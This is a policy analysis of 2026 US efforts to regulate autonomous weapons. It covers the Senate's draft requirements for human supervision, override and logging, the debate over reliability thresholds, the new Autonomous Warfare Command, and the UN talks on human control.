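In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and include substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

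The draft repeats the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". More usefully, it lists what a weapon system needs:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or terminate
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough data for the operator to monitor the system
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

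The draft would also turn the existing review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In a separate bill, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the draft does not include it.

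"Ultimate human responsibility" is the weakest part of the US rules. A supervisor can bear responsibility without being able to influence what happens, which creates the "moral crumple zone" that van Diggelen and colleagues describe. The list of requirements does more to prevent this because it calls for both the means to stop a weapon and the information needed to know when to stop it.

The draft still would not require approval of each attack, and a robot that fires unless the soldier cancels could satisfy every item. The draft is less clear about a robot that nobody is watching. If "supervision" means that someone must be watching, the draft would prohibit this robot, which the directive does not. If it means only that the robot has a stop button, a robot with a jammed link could comply even when nobody could use the button. Congress would need to settle which meaning applies, because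 jamming is the main reason to build a robot that operates unwatched.

The records could be the most valuable item. If an army logged what the software proposed and what the operator did, it could work out how often its soldiers correct the machine and how often they wrongly overrule it. At present it would have to guess from experiments on students. The repository would also address an old failure by collecting near misses in one place, where they are harder to forget. The Patriot near misses of 1991 did not reduce the Army's confidence in the system.

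All this depends on testing, and the draft assigns much of it to the Pentagon's office for operational testing. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, even though the office would have to judge whether weapons work against an enemy who adapts, which is among the most expensive things to test.

### A reliability threshold

A memo about the Coons–Reed bill described human oversight and manual override as necessary "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). Sen. Chris Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) instead emphasizes that the bill would have operators keep the ability to disengage any deployed system, sort weapons into two tiers of risk, and direct the Pentagon to use AI as much as practicable.

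A threshold makes sense, because a person who reviews a very accurate machine can make it less accurate. But for weapons, reliability alone can't determine where the threshold should be, because the answer also depends on how much worse a wrongful attack is than a missed lawful one. In the earlier example, the machine was right 90 per cent of the time, and the soldier's veto was worth having if a wrongful attack was at least 1.8 times as bad as a missed lawful one. If the machine were right 99 per cent of the time, the same soldier would stop 5 wrongful attacks and 99 lawful ones in every thousand, so a wrongful attack would have to be about 20 times as bad for the veto to be worth having.

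Many people would say that killing a family is more than 20 times as bad as letting a fighter escape, so they would keep the veto. Others would point to the soldiers the fighter may go on to kill. Engineers can measure the machine's accuracy, but they can't determine how much worse one mistake is than the other, so a law that sets a threshold should specify who makes that judgment.

### From the June draft to the December bill

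The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The bill stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 because the motion needed 60 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the committee's draft with a bill that the full House had passed.

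Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the House version instead ordered updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons. That would leave the content largely to the Pentagon. According to MeriTalk, the House committee's bill also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying AI models faster. Both chambers wanted the department to collect reports of failures, so that part was the most likely to survive.

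The U.S. House of Representatives' later *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. It is apparently the version that the two chambers negotiated, since it refers to a joint explanatory statement. Its procurement and research titles include sections on autonomy requirements for uninhabited ships, on reconnaissance formations built around drones and on the deputy directors of the testing office, but no section heading in those titles mentions human judgment over weapons.

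That is weak evidence about what happened to the framework, because the Senate Armed Services Committee had listed it under cybersecurity, data and AI, which would normally belong in a later title. The June framework should count as a proposal, and the directive as the rule in force, unless an enacted text shows otherwise.

### Pressure to go faster

The president and the defence secretary were meanwhile pushing the military to adopt AI faster. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on 8 June that President Trump was ordering the armed forces and national security agencies to do so. Coons and Reed introduced their bill the same day. The directive apparently remained in force after the order, since the Arms Control Association still described the directive's review process as current policy that summer.

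On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to quickly bring drones and robots into all the armed services. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command would have "service-like authorities", and that Hegseth wants to combine buying equipment with using it, so that soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs can adapt together. In June, the Senate committee had proposed permitting a similar command.

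A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set the command up. Its leaders issued a memo on 30 November with a series of deadlines, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers |
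| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The command needs legislation, but under the memo the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without it. The start-up funds also depend on a budget bill that may not pass, according to the journalist Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*.

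The directive applies to every part of the department, so it would bind the command even though the command's mission statement, which is about scale, cost and adaptation, doesn't mention human judgment. A more practical concern is that the directive's current text makes the services and Special Operations Command responsible for designing controls, testing weapons and certifying operators, but doesn't assign these duties to the new command by name. The command would need the same duties if it bought its own robots.

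### Too loose or too slow

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the directive with Human Rights Watch, thought it could make autonomous weapons easier to develop. The text gives grounds for these criticisms because it leaves its key phrase undefined, lets the department approve its own weapons and waive its own review, and does not require it to publish the results.

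The secrecy makes the other complaints hard to test. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Human Rights Watch reports that a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons when campaigners asked about this in January 2023. The public can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

The argument that the rules slow fielding is strongest for software that must keep changing. Suppose an enemy changes its jamming or disguises every six weeks and each senior review takes three months. If every response needed a new review, each approved version would be two changes out of date when it arrived. Such delays would conflict directly with Hegseth's plan for rapid adaptation. Edwards warns that countries that avoid automated weapons could suffer a severe disadvantage, and the same warning would apply to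 countries that approve them too slowly.

But the directive requires a new review only when a change goes beyond the earlier approval, and officials could approve a range of expected updates in advance. Breaking Defense (2023) found that the revision imposed no major new limits and made an "amorphous" process usable by adding a flowchart and a working group to advise programmes. No public example shows the review delaying a useful weapon. Some programmes may have avoided autonomy to escape the paperwork, which would be a real drawback, but nobody has shown this.

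Today's ground robots offer little support for the argument that senior review is too slow. The assault near Lyptsi would not have needed review, because a person controlled each machine, and the directive does not cover supply robots. Review would begin to matter for robots that choose human targets, where a delay of some months seems acceptable in exchange for an independent check.

In October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the defence bill. Putting the rules into law would address one complaint about their looseness, since the department could no longer change them alone. But the vague phrase would remain, and it would be harder to correct.

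### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. By early 2023, according to the Harvard clinic, the United States and nine other countries investing heavily in military AI had consistently resisted calls to negotiate a binding treaty. The nine included Britain, Israel and India as well as China and Russia, so the resistance did not follow the usual alliances.

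The UN expert group's working phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is close to the American one but adds "control". A commander who set a robot's limits in the morning has exercised judgment over what it does that afternoon. If the enemy then jams the link, the commander can no longer change or stop the robot, and has "control" only if limits set in advance count. Van Diggelen and colleagues would count them as prior control. A government that wanted a human to be able to call off the attack would need a treaty that explicitly requires this.
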